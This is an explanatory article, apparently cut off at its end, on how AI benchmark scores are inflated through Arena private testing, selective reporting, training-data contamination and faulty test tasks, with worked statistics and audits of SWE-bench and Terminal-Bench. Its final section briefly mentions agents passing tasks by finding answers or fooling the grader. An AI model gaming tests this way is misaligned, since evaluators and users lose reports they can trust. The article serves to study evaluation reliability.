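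The study covers about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Arena's public data left out private tests, so Singh and colleagues also collected about 5,900 battles between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models in each one to identify themselves. Based on the answers, they attributed 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that work with images. No private model appeared to come from an academic laboratory.

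These counts are approximate. Models sometimes give the wrong answer when asked who made them, and the researchers could not attribute 14 of the private models to anyone. Sampling about 150 battles a day could also have missed some private models. But private testing was clearly common. LMArena's own *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

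Arena gave the results of a private test only to the developer, which could then withdraw the version or release it. The public saw one rating and could not tell whether it was the only one or the best of 27.

Singh and colleagues also criticised how Arena chose which models to show. They found that companies with closed models received 61.4% of all battle data, and that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement matters because users' prompts change over time. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed reordered the ranking. Arena's operators replied that they show the best models more often to give users a better experience.

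### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests N identical copies of a model whose true rating is μ. Each copy gets a score of μ plus a chance error, and the errors average zero. The developer publishes the highest score, which is μ plus the largest of the N errors. The largest error is never smaller than the first copy's error and is often larger, so its average is above zero. The published score is therefore too high on average, even though each individual score is unbiased.

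The size of the gain is easiest to work out for two copies. Call their errors a and b. The larger of any two numbers is their midpoint plus half the distance between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The larger of two errors, a and b, equals their midpoint plus half the gap between them. The midpoint averages zero. If each error follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, the difference a − b has a standard deviation of σ√2 and an average size of σ√2 × √(2/π), or 2σ/√π. Half of that is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. With a standard error of 10 points, testing two identical copies and publishing the better score gains about 6 points on average.

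Larger N has no equally simple formula, but statistical tables give the average of the largest of N normal errors. It is 1.54σ for ten copies and 2.00σ for 27, or gains of about 15 and 20 points. The gain grows more slowly as N increases, so going from 27 copies to 54 would add only about 3 points.

On Arena, new votes gradually dilute this gain. If a model had n₀ votes when the developer selected it and then receives n₁ fresh ones, its rating is roughly a weighted average of the two sets. Only the first set contains the lucky error, so

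remaining gain ≈ initial gain × n₀/(n₀ + n₁)

The table applies this to a model with 1,200 private votes, enough for a standard error of about 10 points.

| Identical copies tested | Gain at selection | After 2,000 fresh votes | After 10,800 fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 points | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 20.0 points | 7.5 | 2.0 |

The gain from publishing only the best score is largest on launch day, when developers quote the rating in their announcements and journalists report it. Later votes correct the rating on the leaderboard, but the launch coverage still shows the original one.

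### The live test and Arena's reply

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each plus or minus about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

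LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since the standard error of the 17-point gap is about 15 points, and two identical models with these margins would differ by about 12 points on average. But the result also supports the criticism, because a developer who publishes the better of two scores exploits this noise, which here was enough to move a model past four others.

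The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is probably not all luck. But one pair of models is weak evidence of how much versions usually differ.

The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing can raise a score. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer testing many versions of differing quality, but a draft of their paper reported inconsistent gains of about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. By the method above, a 50-point gain from 20 versions requires scores with a standard deviation of 27 points, and a 100-point gain from 10 versions requires 65. The final paper's abstract and the researchers' conference slides give no figure for the gain,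 so neither number is a sound estimate.

Arena estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. The calculation for identical copies gives about 14 points in that case, which is reasonably close.

A later estimate also suggests that luck adds little to a score once a model has many votes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, repeatedly resampled 4,676 Arena battles to see how much the best of 27 scores would exceed the true score. With a median of 163 battles per model, the gain was 45 points. At 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch on the live leaderboard, the projected gain was about 10 points. This drop matches the square-root rule, by which 21 times as many votes should cut the error by a factor of about 4.6.

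Replacing the human voters with a language model as judge would make the problem worse. Messing projects a gain of 41 points at the same number of battles with one judge and one prompt, because that judge's quirks do not average out over more battles. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduces the projected gain to 7 points. Messing declares several interests, including shares in AI-related companies, past work at Facebook and an accepted job offer from Google DeepMind.

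Arena also defended its private testing as fair. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge that Arena reserved private testing for a favoured few. However, Arena also promised to "explicitly state" in future that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the published policy had not made this clear to developers who might have used the option.

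### Luck and voters' taste

Much of the dispute comes from treating two effects as one. Luck makes the best-scoring of several equally good versions look better than it is, and collecting fresh votes on that version removes this effect. Arena's voters can also really prefer one version to another, and that difference remains in fresh votes.

Suppose 27 versions have true Arena ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the chance error in each score also has a standard deviation of 10 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the highest will be about 28 points above the average version. Half of that lead is luck and will fade as more people vote, but the other 14 points will remain because users prefer that version.

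Arena's operators regard the lasting part as a benefit. In their reply, they wrote that a good benchmark should help people find the best model, and in a post quoted by The Decoder, they called it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers serve the preferences of millions of people. This is a fair defence if readers treat an Arena rating as a measure of what Arena's voters like. A developer that releases the most popular of several finished models gives its customers something they are likely to enjoy using.

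The defence is weaker when readers take the rating as a measure of general ability. Voters judge short conversations, often without checking the facts, and a friendly or well-formatted answer can beat a better one. Llama 4 shows how much a model's rating and its general ability can differ. Maverick's experimental version ranked second on Arena, but the released version answered only 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) on the website Fiction.live's test of understanding long stories, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is imperfect because the two Maverick versions were different, but a customer who needed a model for long documents could not have learned about this kind of weakness from an Arena rating.

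Luck also can't explain most of what happened to Maverick. The battles Arena published showed that the model had a distinctive style, and it ranked three places lower with style control on. More votes on the experimental version would have given a more precise estimate of its popularity, but no information about the version people could download. Private tests can strengthen this effect over time, because they also give developers conversation data to train on.

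### What Arena has changed

Arena's first changes came within weeks. On 27 May, LMArena (2025) published a policy that labeled a rating "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label stayed until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. A developer that tested exactly ten versions could still gain about 15 points from luck, given a standard error of 10 points, without the label.

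Arena had closed that gap by April 2026. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the label, now "preliminary", to every model that the developer tested anonymously before release. But the policy no longer specifies a number of fresh votes, only "enough" of them. Arena could completely remove the luck involved in picking the best-scoring version by rating the released model only on fresh votes, since those votes played no part in choosing it.

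Arena also addressed the problem that Llama 4 exposed. A developer may put a model on the leaderboard up to two weeks before its public release, but must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the released version.

The table compares the main recommendations of Singh and colleagues with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

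| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, and forbid withdrawals | No. Developers see private results first and can withdraw unreleased versions. Once testing of a public model begins, they cannot stop it |
| Set and publish a limit on private versions per developer | No. Developers may test several, subject to capacity |
| Set clear rules for retiring models | Partly. Arena publishes a list of retired models but keeps broad discretion over which to retire |
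| Show models in battles according to statistical need | No. Selection is typically uniform, with adjustments, and Arena reweights the votes to correct for uneven selection |
| Publish the models tested, the retirements and how often each model appears | Partly. Arena publishes retirements and keeps a log of changes to its method, but private tests remain anonymous |

Arena now shares less data than it promised. In May 2025, LMArena said it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July, so that anyone could reproduce it. Under its 2026 policies, it shares only "a fraction of the data", which lets outsiders check the method but not recalculate the published ratings exactly.

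The changes make a lucky rating less likely to mislead for long, and they make it harder to rank one model and release another. But readers still can't see how many versions a developer tried. Disclosing that number was the paper's central request, and without it nobody outside the developer can work out how much to discount a score at launch.

### Hidden versions on fixed benchmarks

When a benchmark's items are public, a developer can do the same without anyone's cooperation. It can test as many versions as it likes on its own computers and vary the prompts and grading settings until it finds a favourable combination. On the 100-item test from the first section, a model with a true score of 83% has a standard error of 3.8 points. The best of ten equally good versions would score about 6 points too high if their errors were independent.

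On a fixed benchmark, this luck stays in the score until someone tests the model on new items, whereas on Arena it fades as new votes come in.

But versions of one model are usually closely related and tend to get the same items right and wrong. Chance therefore tends to raise or lower their scores together, so picking the best one gains less. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the gain of 6 points becomes 3.

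Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examine how testing many versions and publishing the best score affects claims that one model beats another. In their illustrations, 27 related versions warrant as much caution as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Similarity is hard to judge even with full data. In one family of five models, the correlation was 0.90 across individual items but only 0.46 for the combined score on two benchmarks. The combined score weighted both benchmarks equally, so most of its chance error came from the smaller one, GSM8K, on which the models agreed less.

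Nobody outside the developer knows how many versions it tested, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden versions it would take for a published lead to stop being statistically significant. They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of downloadable models, and compared each model with the one directly below it. Of 394 such leads, 391 were too small to be significant even if the developer had tested only one version.

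The few clearer leads differed greatly in how well they held up when hidden testing was taken into account. The third-placed model's lead was no longer supported if its developer had tried as few as three versions. Whether the first-placed model's lead held up depended on how similar the hidden versions were, which outsiders can't measure. On a newer edition of the leaderboard, one lead held up under every adjustment the researchers showed. Most gaps between neighbouring models were already too small to mean anything, so hidden testing is a serious concern mainly for leads that would otherwise look convincing.

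### Choosing which benchmarks to publish

A developer can also test just one version and select which benchmarks to report. Suppose it compares its model with an equally able rival on 20 benchmarks. Chance alone produces a gap on each, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer then publishes its results on the five benchmarks where its model did best.

The five largest of 20 normally distributed errors average about 1.21 standard deviations above zero, so the published table shows an average lead of about 3.6 points. The developer's model has a more than 99% chance of leading on at least five benchmarks. The table misleads readers about which model is better, even though every number in it is correct.

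Real models have different strengths, which makes the effect larger and more durable. Suppose the true gaps between the two models still average zero but vary across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points. Adding the chance error gives observed gaps with a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²), or 5 points. The best five benchmarks now show an average lead of about 6 points. Repeating those five tests with new items would leave a lead of about 4 points, because real differences account for 16/25 of the variance.

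A retest would therefore seem to confirm the developer's claim, but it would be evidence of a lead only in those five abilities, not of a general lead. Readers need the other 15 results because new test items can correct for luck but not for the choice of benchmarks.

Developers can combine both kinds of selection by using a different version for each benchmark. LeCun's remark about Llama 4, which Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes from the Financial Times, describes this practice. Suppose one version scores 80 in mathematics and 70 in conversation, and another scores 70 in mathematics and 80 in conversation. A table that reports the better score for each ability shows 80 for both, but anyone who downloads either version will get a model that scores 10 points lower on one of them than the table shows.

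Selective reporting is hard to spot in a launch table because a missing benchmark can have an innocent explanation. The developer may have considered it outdated, too expensive to run or irrelevant to its customers, or different harnesses may have made the results difficult to compare. If a company drops a benchmark that it included in its previous announcement, readers have reason to ask for the result, but the omission doesn't show that the result was bad. The developer could answer the question in advance by naming the benchmarks before running them and publishing every score.

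## Training on the test

A developer can also raise a score by training the model on the test items or close imitations of them. Unlike choosing the best of many results, this changes the model itself, so the extra points appear in every later run of the same test. Accidental contamination of the training data has the same effect.

### How test items reach the training data

The most obvious way for test items to enter training data is through the open web. Benchmark designers publish their items so that others can run the test, other people copy them into papers, tutorials and code repositories, and developers collect those pages as training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search tool for very large text collections, looked for benchmark items in DCLM-baseline, a public training corpus built from about a decade of web crawls. It found 27.7% of MMLU's items contaminated,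 along with about 32% of the items in ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions. GSM8K and several coding tests were still relatively clean. These figures measure how much of each test a model could have trained on, but a developer may filter such items out, and a model retains only some of its training text.

Items can also leak during testing. A researcher who tests a company's model online has to send it the questions, and the company may keep them and use them for training. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviewed research papers and concluded that about 42% of them had leaked data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. The leaks totaled about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. OpenAI received these samples, but the review doesn't show that it trained on them. Leaks of this kind matter because they can expose a test that nobody posted on the web.

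Developers also buy practice tasks that look like the test for use in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training reinforces the strategies that worked. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this market for Epoch AI's newsletter, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. They describe one product that consists of a code repository with a bug to fix and software tests to pass, the same format as SWE-bench Verified. The data company Surge AI advertises coding tasks in its catalogue, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, as "Compatible with SWE-bench out of the box" and promises "published gains on public benchmarks". Such tasks may teach a model programming, the format of the test, or both.

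In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues trained models of several sizes on either a benchmark's test set or synthetic data that resembled it but contained no test items. They measured how much each kind of data widened the gap between a model's accuracy on the benchmark and its accuracy on a matched set of held-out questions. The synthetic data could widen this gap, and so distort the benchmark score, as much as the test set itself.

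Finally, a developer can put the test items into the training data on purpose, which leaves much the same traces as an accident.

### What memorised items do to a score

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the test items and always gets those right. It solves the rest at its true success rate, p. Its expected score is

score = c + (1 − c)p

If p is 0.60 and c is 0.25, the score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 0.70. A model that can solve 60% of such problems appears to solve 70%. Subtracting p from the score gives the size of the inflation:

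inflation = c(1 − p)

The same 25% of memorised items would add 17.5 points to the score of a model with a true rate of 30%, but only 2.5 points to that of a model with a true rate of 90%, which would have solved most of those items anyway. Contamination therefore raises the scores of weaker models most. If two models have memorised the same share c of the items, the gap between their scores shrinks to (1 − c) times the true gap, but the better model stays ahead.

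Unequal contamination can reverse the order. Suppose model A has a true rate of 65% and has memorised nothing, and model B has a true rate of 60%. B overtakes A when

c > (0.65 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.125

Memorising one item in eight is enough to cancel a real five-point deficit.

The formula assumes that the memorised items are as hard as the others. In the first example, the model's score would still be 60% if it had memorised only items it could already solve, but 85% if it had memorised only items it would otherwise fail. Real contamination could produce any score in that range, so knowing c alone doesn't give an exact correction.

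### Why OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified is based on a bug report or change request that the maintainers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. The grader runs software tests that the model can't see. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the problem only if all the tests pass.

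The original SWE-bench of 2023 had 2,294 such problems from 12 projects, and many were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three per problem, and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* counts 93 developers in that effort. It once put the remaining error rate at 5 to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

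OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. By then the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or faults in the test explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138.

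In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that a correct fix did not need. The tests for one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

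OpenAI also found contamination, first in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, over 15 turns each. All three could reproduce material from some of the problems. GPT-5.2 gave the exact official fix to one problem after a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and fix when given only its ID. This shows that each model had trained on some of the material, but OpenAI did not publish the share of problems affected,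 so the results don't give a value for c.

The faulty tests increase the effect of contamination on scores. When a test requires a name that the description omits, a model that hasn't seen the fix will nearly always fail, so memorising the fix gains almost full credit for the problem. If recall explains all 31 of GPT-5.2's unexpected successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score on the 500 problems. Some of those successes may instead have been good guesses based on the project's naming habits.

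The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing, so the sample was bound to contain a higher share of faults than the rest. About 82 of the audited problems were faulty, which is at least 16.4% of the full 500, since the audit did not cover the other 362. Some of those may have the opposite fault, with tests so weak that wrong patches pass, which a sample of failures would tend to miss.

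If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* cites a score of 93.9%. A model with that score on all 500 original problems must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed the hidden requirements, but the score alone doesn't show which.

### What auditors found in SWE-bench Pro

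OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built it from longer tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and made 731 of them public. Leading models scored about 23% when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cautions that some of the difference reflects Pro's harder tasks rather than contamination.

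The formula shows why subtracting one score from the other doesn't measure contamination. Even if Pro were completely clean, a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified could come from a true rate of 70% with no items memorised, 60% with 25% memorised, or 23% with 61% memorised. Contamination explains the whole gap only in the last case, which requires the two tests to be equally hard.

The same questioning method gave OpenAI more direct evidence of some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but the cases were much rarer, and no model could recite a complete official fix. Developers have since acknowledged the problem when launching models. Ganhotra points to an April 2026 note about "evidence of memorization" beside GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score, and to a footnote in which Anthropic reported that its checks had flagged some problems in both benchmarks.

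SWE-bench Pro also had many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*) describes an audit that began after top scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a review by engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

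These percentages cover the whole public set, unlike the earlier 59.4%, but they omit any faults that the filter missed. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks, which outsiders need to recalculate a score on only the sound tasks.

Scale AI later revised the benchmark with Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, a total of 480, or 66%. This is compatible with OpenAI's 30% because it includes every task for which the team changed any file, even if only a grading script. The team's own audits had flagged 200 tasks, the same number that OpenAI's agents had flagged. The table groups the 480 tasks by their main fault.

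| Main fault | Tasks | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment | 247 | Too low |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 141 | Too low |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 34 | Too high |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 22 | Too high |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Too low |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

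Most of the faults could make a correct solution fail, so the old scores may have understated what models could do on those tasks. A separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, refined 102 tasks, starting from public complaints and outside audits.

On the 642 tasks that remain in V2, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. Even after the repairs, it is unclear how much of this performance comes from memorization. V2 blocks internet access so that a model can't look up a fix during the test, but the tasks still come from public projects, so a model may have learned the fixes in training.

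### Training on Arena conversations

Arena has no fixed items to memorise, but a developer can train a model on conversations like the ones Arena users will have. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment on how much this helps. The researchers further trained three versions of one of Cohere's small base models, changing only the share of the training data that came from Arena battles. The rest of the data included mathematics, coding and multilingual examples.

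They tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also ran MMLU to see whether any gain carried over.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2.2 points, so random variation in the prompts can't explain the rise. The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact figures are less certain. They did not tune the training settings and expect a developer who did to gain more.

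LMArena replied that ArenaHard is different from Arena. ArenaHard is a static benchmark judged by a model, whereas Arena collects new prompts and human votes, so the experiment does not support the claim that training on Arena data could raise performance on Arena itself by 112%. The 112% is the relative increase from 23.5 to 49.9.

Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. But a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, which could learn habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. The experiment is good evidence that such training helps with Arena-style prompts, and it makes some gain on Arena likely, but it doesn't show how large that gain would be.

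### How to detect contamination

The most direct check is to search the training data for test items. Usually only the developer can do this, and a search for copied text misses paraphrases and imitations. Thankaraj and colleagues had more success with gradient similarity, which compares how two pieces of training data would change a model, but that method was also imperfect.

Finding overlap between a test and the training data doesn't show how much it raised a model's score. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did far better on the problems that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32 to 62.5%. Overlap may not explain the whole gap, since problems with many near-copies online are often routine.

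Outsiders can write fresh items of equal difficulty and compare the scores. The score on fresh items estimates p, and rearranging the formula gives

c = (old score − fresh score)/(1 − fresh score)

With scores of 70% and 60%, c is 0.10/0.40, or 25%. The estimate needs a fairly large test. With 100 items in each set, the 95% margin on that ten-point drop is about 13 points, so the drop could be due to chance. A drop of this size reaches statistical significance at about 173 items in each set.

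The fresh items must also be as difficult as the originals, which is the harder requirement to meet. If they are even slightly more difficult, a model that never trained on the test will look contaminated. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that in 2019 Recht and colleagues built fresh test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images. Scores dropped on both, although the standard practice was to train only on the separate training images.

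Rewriting existing items keeps the difficulty closer to that of the original test. Thankaraj and colleagues gave the GSM8K problems new settings but kept the solution steps the same, and models trained on imitations of the benchmark did much worse on the new version. This kind of rewrite can fail to detect a model that has learned the solution steps as a template.

Evaluators can also use items written after the model's training data ends. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add recent questions and programming problems for this reason. But *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date does not guarantee that a test is uncontaminated, and that a new question may repeat an old one. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (Reiter, 2025) adds that the date offers no protection if a model can search the web during the test.

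OpenAI's questioning of the three models tested for verbatim recall. A long, exact quotation is strong evidence that a model has seen the text, but failure to quote proves little, because a model may remember enough to pass without being able to recite the fix. False alarms are also possible. GPT-5 had access to the official fixes and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used a second judge to check the strongest cases. A short or conventional fix may also match by coincidence.

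A canary string is a unique run of characters that a benchmark's designers put in its files. Developers can filter out any document that contains it, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete it. OpenAI recommends strict use of canary strings. They fail when someone copies the questions without the string, and they can't protect material that was public before the benchmark existed, such as the bug reports and fixes in SWE-bench. A model may also know the string from a page that quotes it without any test items.

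### Hardt on equal preparation and rankings

Hardt's remedy of equal practice assumes that developers will train for the tasks in a test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish this from training on the test items, which they call wrongful. They say that training for the task, for instance by including many multiple-choice questions in the training data, is "not a malpractice". They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave the runners who did it an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became common practice.

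Their evidence comes from 56 base models, which developers had not yet tuned for conversation. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all 56 on the same practice data, and the advantage of the newer models disappeared. They also compared older models with copies trained on the practice data, and the copies had a similar advantage.

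A further experiment suggests that the newer models' advantage on MMLU came mainly from being better at multiple choice, not from memorised answers. When models had to judge how likely each answer was as a continuation of the text, the newer ones had no clear advantage on ARC Challenge or HellaSwag, a test of common sense. An advantage appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as options A to D, and the advantage on MMLU vanished when they removed the options. The newer models therefore did not necessarily know more than the older ones.

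In his essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt also argues that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Besides the ImageNot result, his evidence is that image classifiers ranked in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. He doubts that rankings carry over this way for language models, which have had different amounts of training for the tests.

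Good evidence supports that doubt. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all 56 models equal practice, the models moved in the rankings by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the models as released, τ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average. After equal practice it rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs.

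Other results suggest that rankings are more stable than this. Paul found that they barely changed across 264,761 paraphrased questions, with τ above 0.9. Rankings also held between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, although the score he cites fell from 93.9% to 77.8%. *Uncheatable Eval* notes that inflated scores need not reorder a leaderboard. These findings fit the arithmetic above, in which contamination preserves the order if it affects all models about equally. But a paraphrase leaves the type of question unchanged, so a model trained on that type keeps its advantage.

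Even a stable ranking is little help in comparing models with similar scores. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that neighbours in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ in score by less than the errors in its tests. Correcting those errors reordered the neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each system's passes did.

Equal practice also has limits. It requires suitable training data, and Zhang and colleagues could use only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples and models with no more than 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. It also shows only which model will be best after practice. That helps a company that plans to train a model further on its own work, but many buyers use a model as sold and need to know how well it works now.

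## Test set-ups, and models that cheat while being tested

Two evaluators can get very different scores from the same model on the same test items if they allow different numbers of attempts, set different time limits, or connect the model to its tools through different harnesses. These choices matter most in tests of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent also has more chances than a chatbot to pass a task by finding the answer rather than working it out, or by fooling the grader, and evaluators have to decide how to score it when it does.

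### How the number of attempts changes a score

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving an item on each try. The evaluator allows three independent tries and counts the item as solved if any of them succeeds. The model then fails only when all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Its score rises from 40% to 78%. For a success rate of p and k tries,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

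Other rules turn the same three tries into other scores.

| Rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over the three tries | 40% |
| At least two tries succeed | 35% |
| Any try succeeds | 78% |
| All three tries succeed | 6% |

Each rule suits a different use. The 78% is the relevant figure for a programmer who can quickly test three candidate fixes and keep the one that works. A company that lets an agent work unsupervised cares more about how often the agent succeeds on every attempt.

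The 78% figure also holds only if every item is equally hard for the model. If the model always solves 40% of the items and never solves the rest, extra tries leave the score at 40%. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases, so a reader can't calculate the single-try score from a best-of-three score.

Researchers call the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds pass@k. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, estimate it with a standard formula. If the evaluator runs n attempts at an item and c of them succeed,

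pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose two of five attempts succeed. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, and only one of those groups consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 90%. Putting the observed 40% into the simpler formula would give 78%, an estimate that is too low on average.

### Faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench

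Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, such as configuring a web server or speeding up a database query. Each task, which Buchanan and colleagues compare to a timed exam, has written instructions, a software environment, a reference solution, grading code, and limits on time, memory and processors. A fault in any of these parts can change the score.

The benchmark's designers had people and language models review the tasks before release, and also tested them for exploits. Users still filed more than 50 fault reports within months. Buchanan and colleagues combined those reports with records of past runs and had AI agents check every task and propose repairs. Human maintainers accepted or rejected each repair. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, or 31%. In 16 tasks the instructions did not match the grading code, 12 had broken because outside software or web pages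 had changed, and eight had problems with their environment or resource limits. Some tasks had more than one fault.

The team released the repaired tasks as Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points. The published results for individual tasks imply an average rise of about 4 points, and five tasks account for 63% of all the change. The old grading code had often rejected valid solutions to these five tasks. One of them requires a program that works in both C and Python, and its success rate rose from 5% to 80%. A few repairs lowered scores. Success on a typesetting task fell from 53% to 37% because a broken environment had let wrong answers pass.

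The ranking changed much less than the scores. The rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness gained over 7 points more than the general trend and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mainly helped agents that could solve hard tasks. The faulty version had therefore made the gap between strong and weak agents look smaller than it was.

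### Time limits and harnesses

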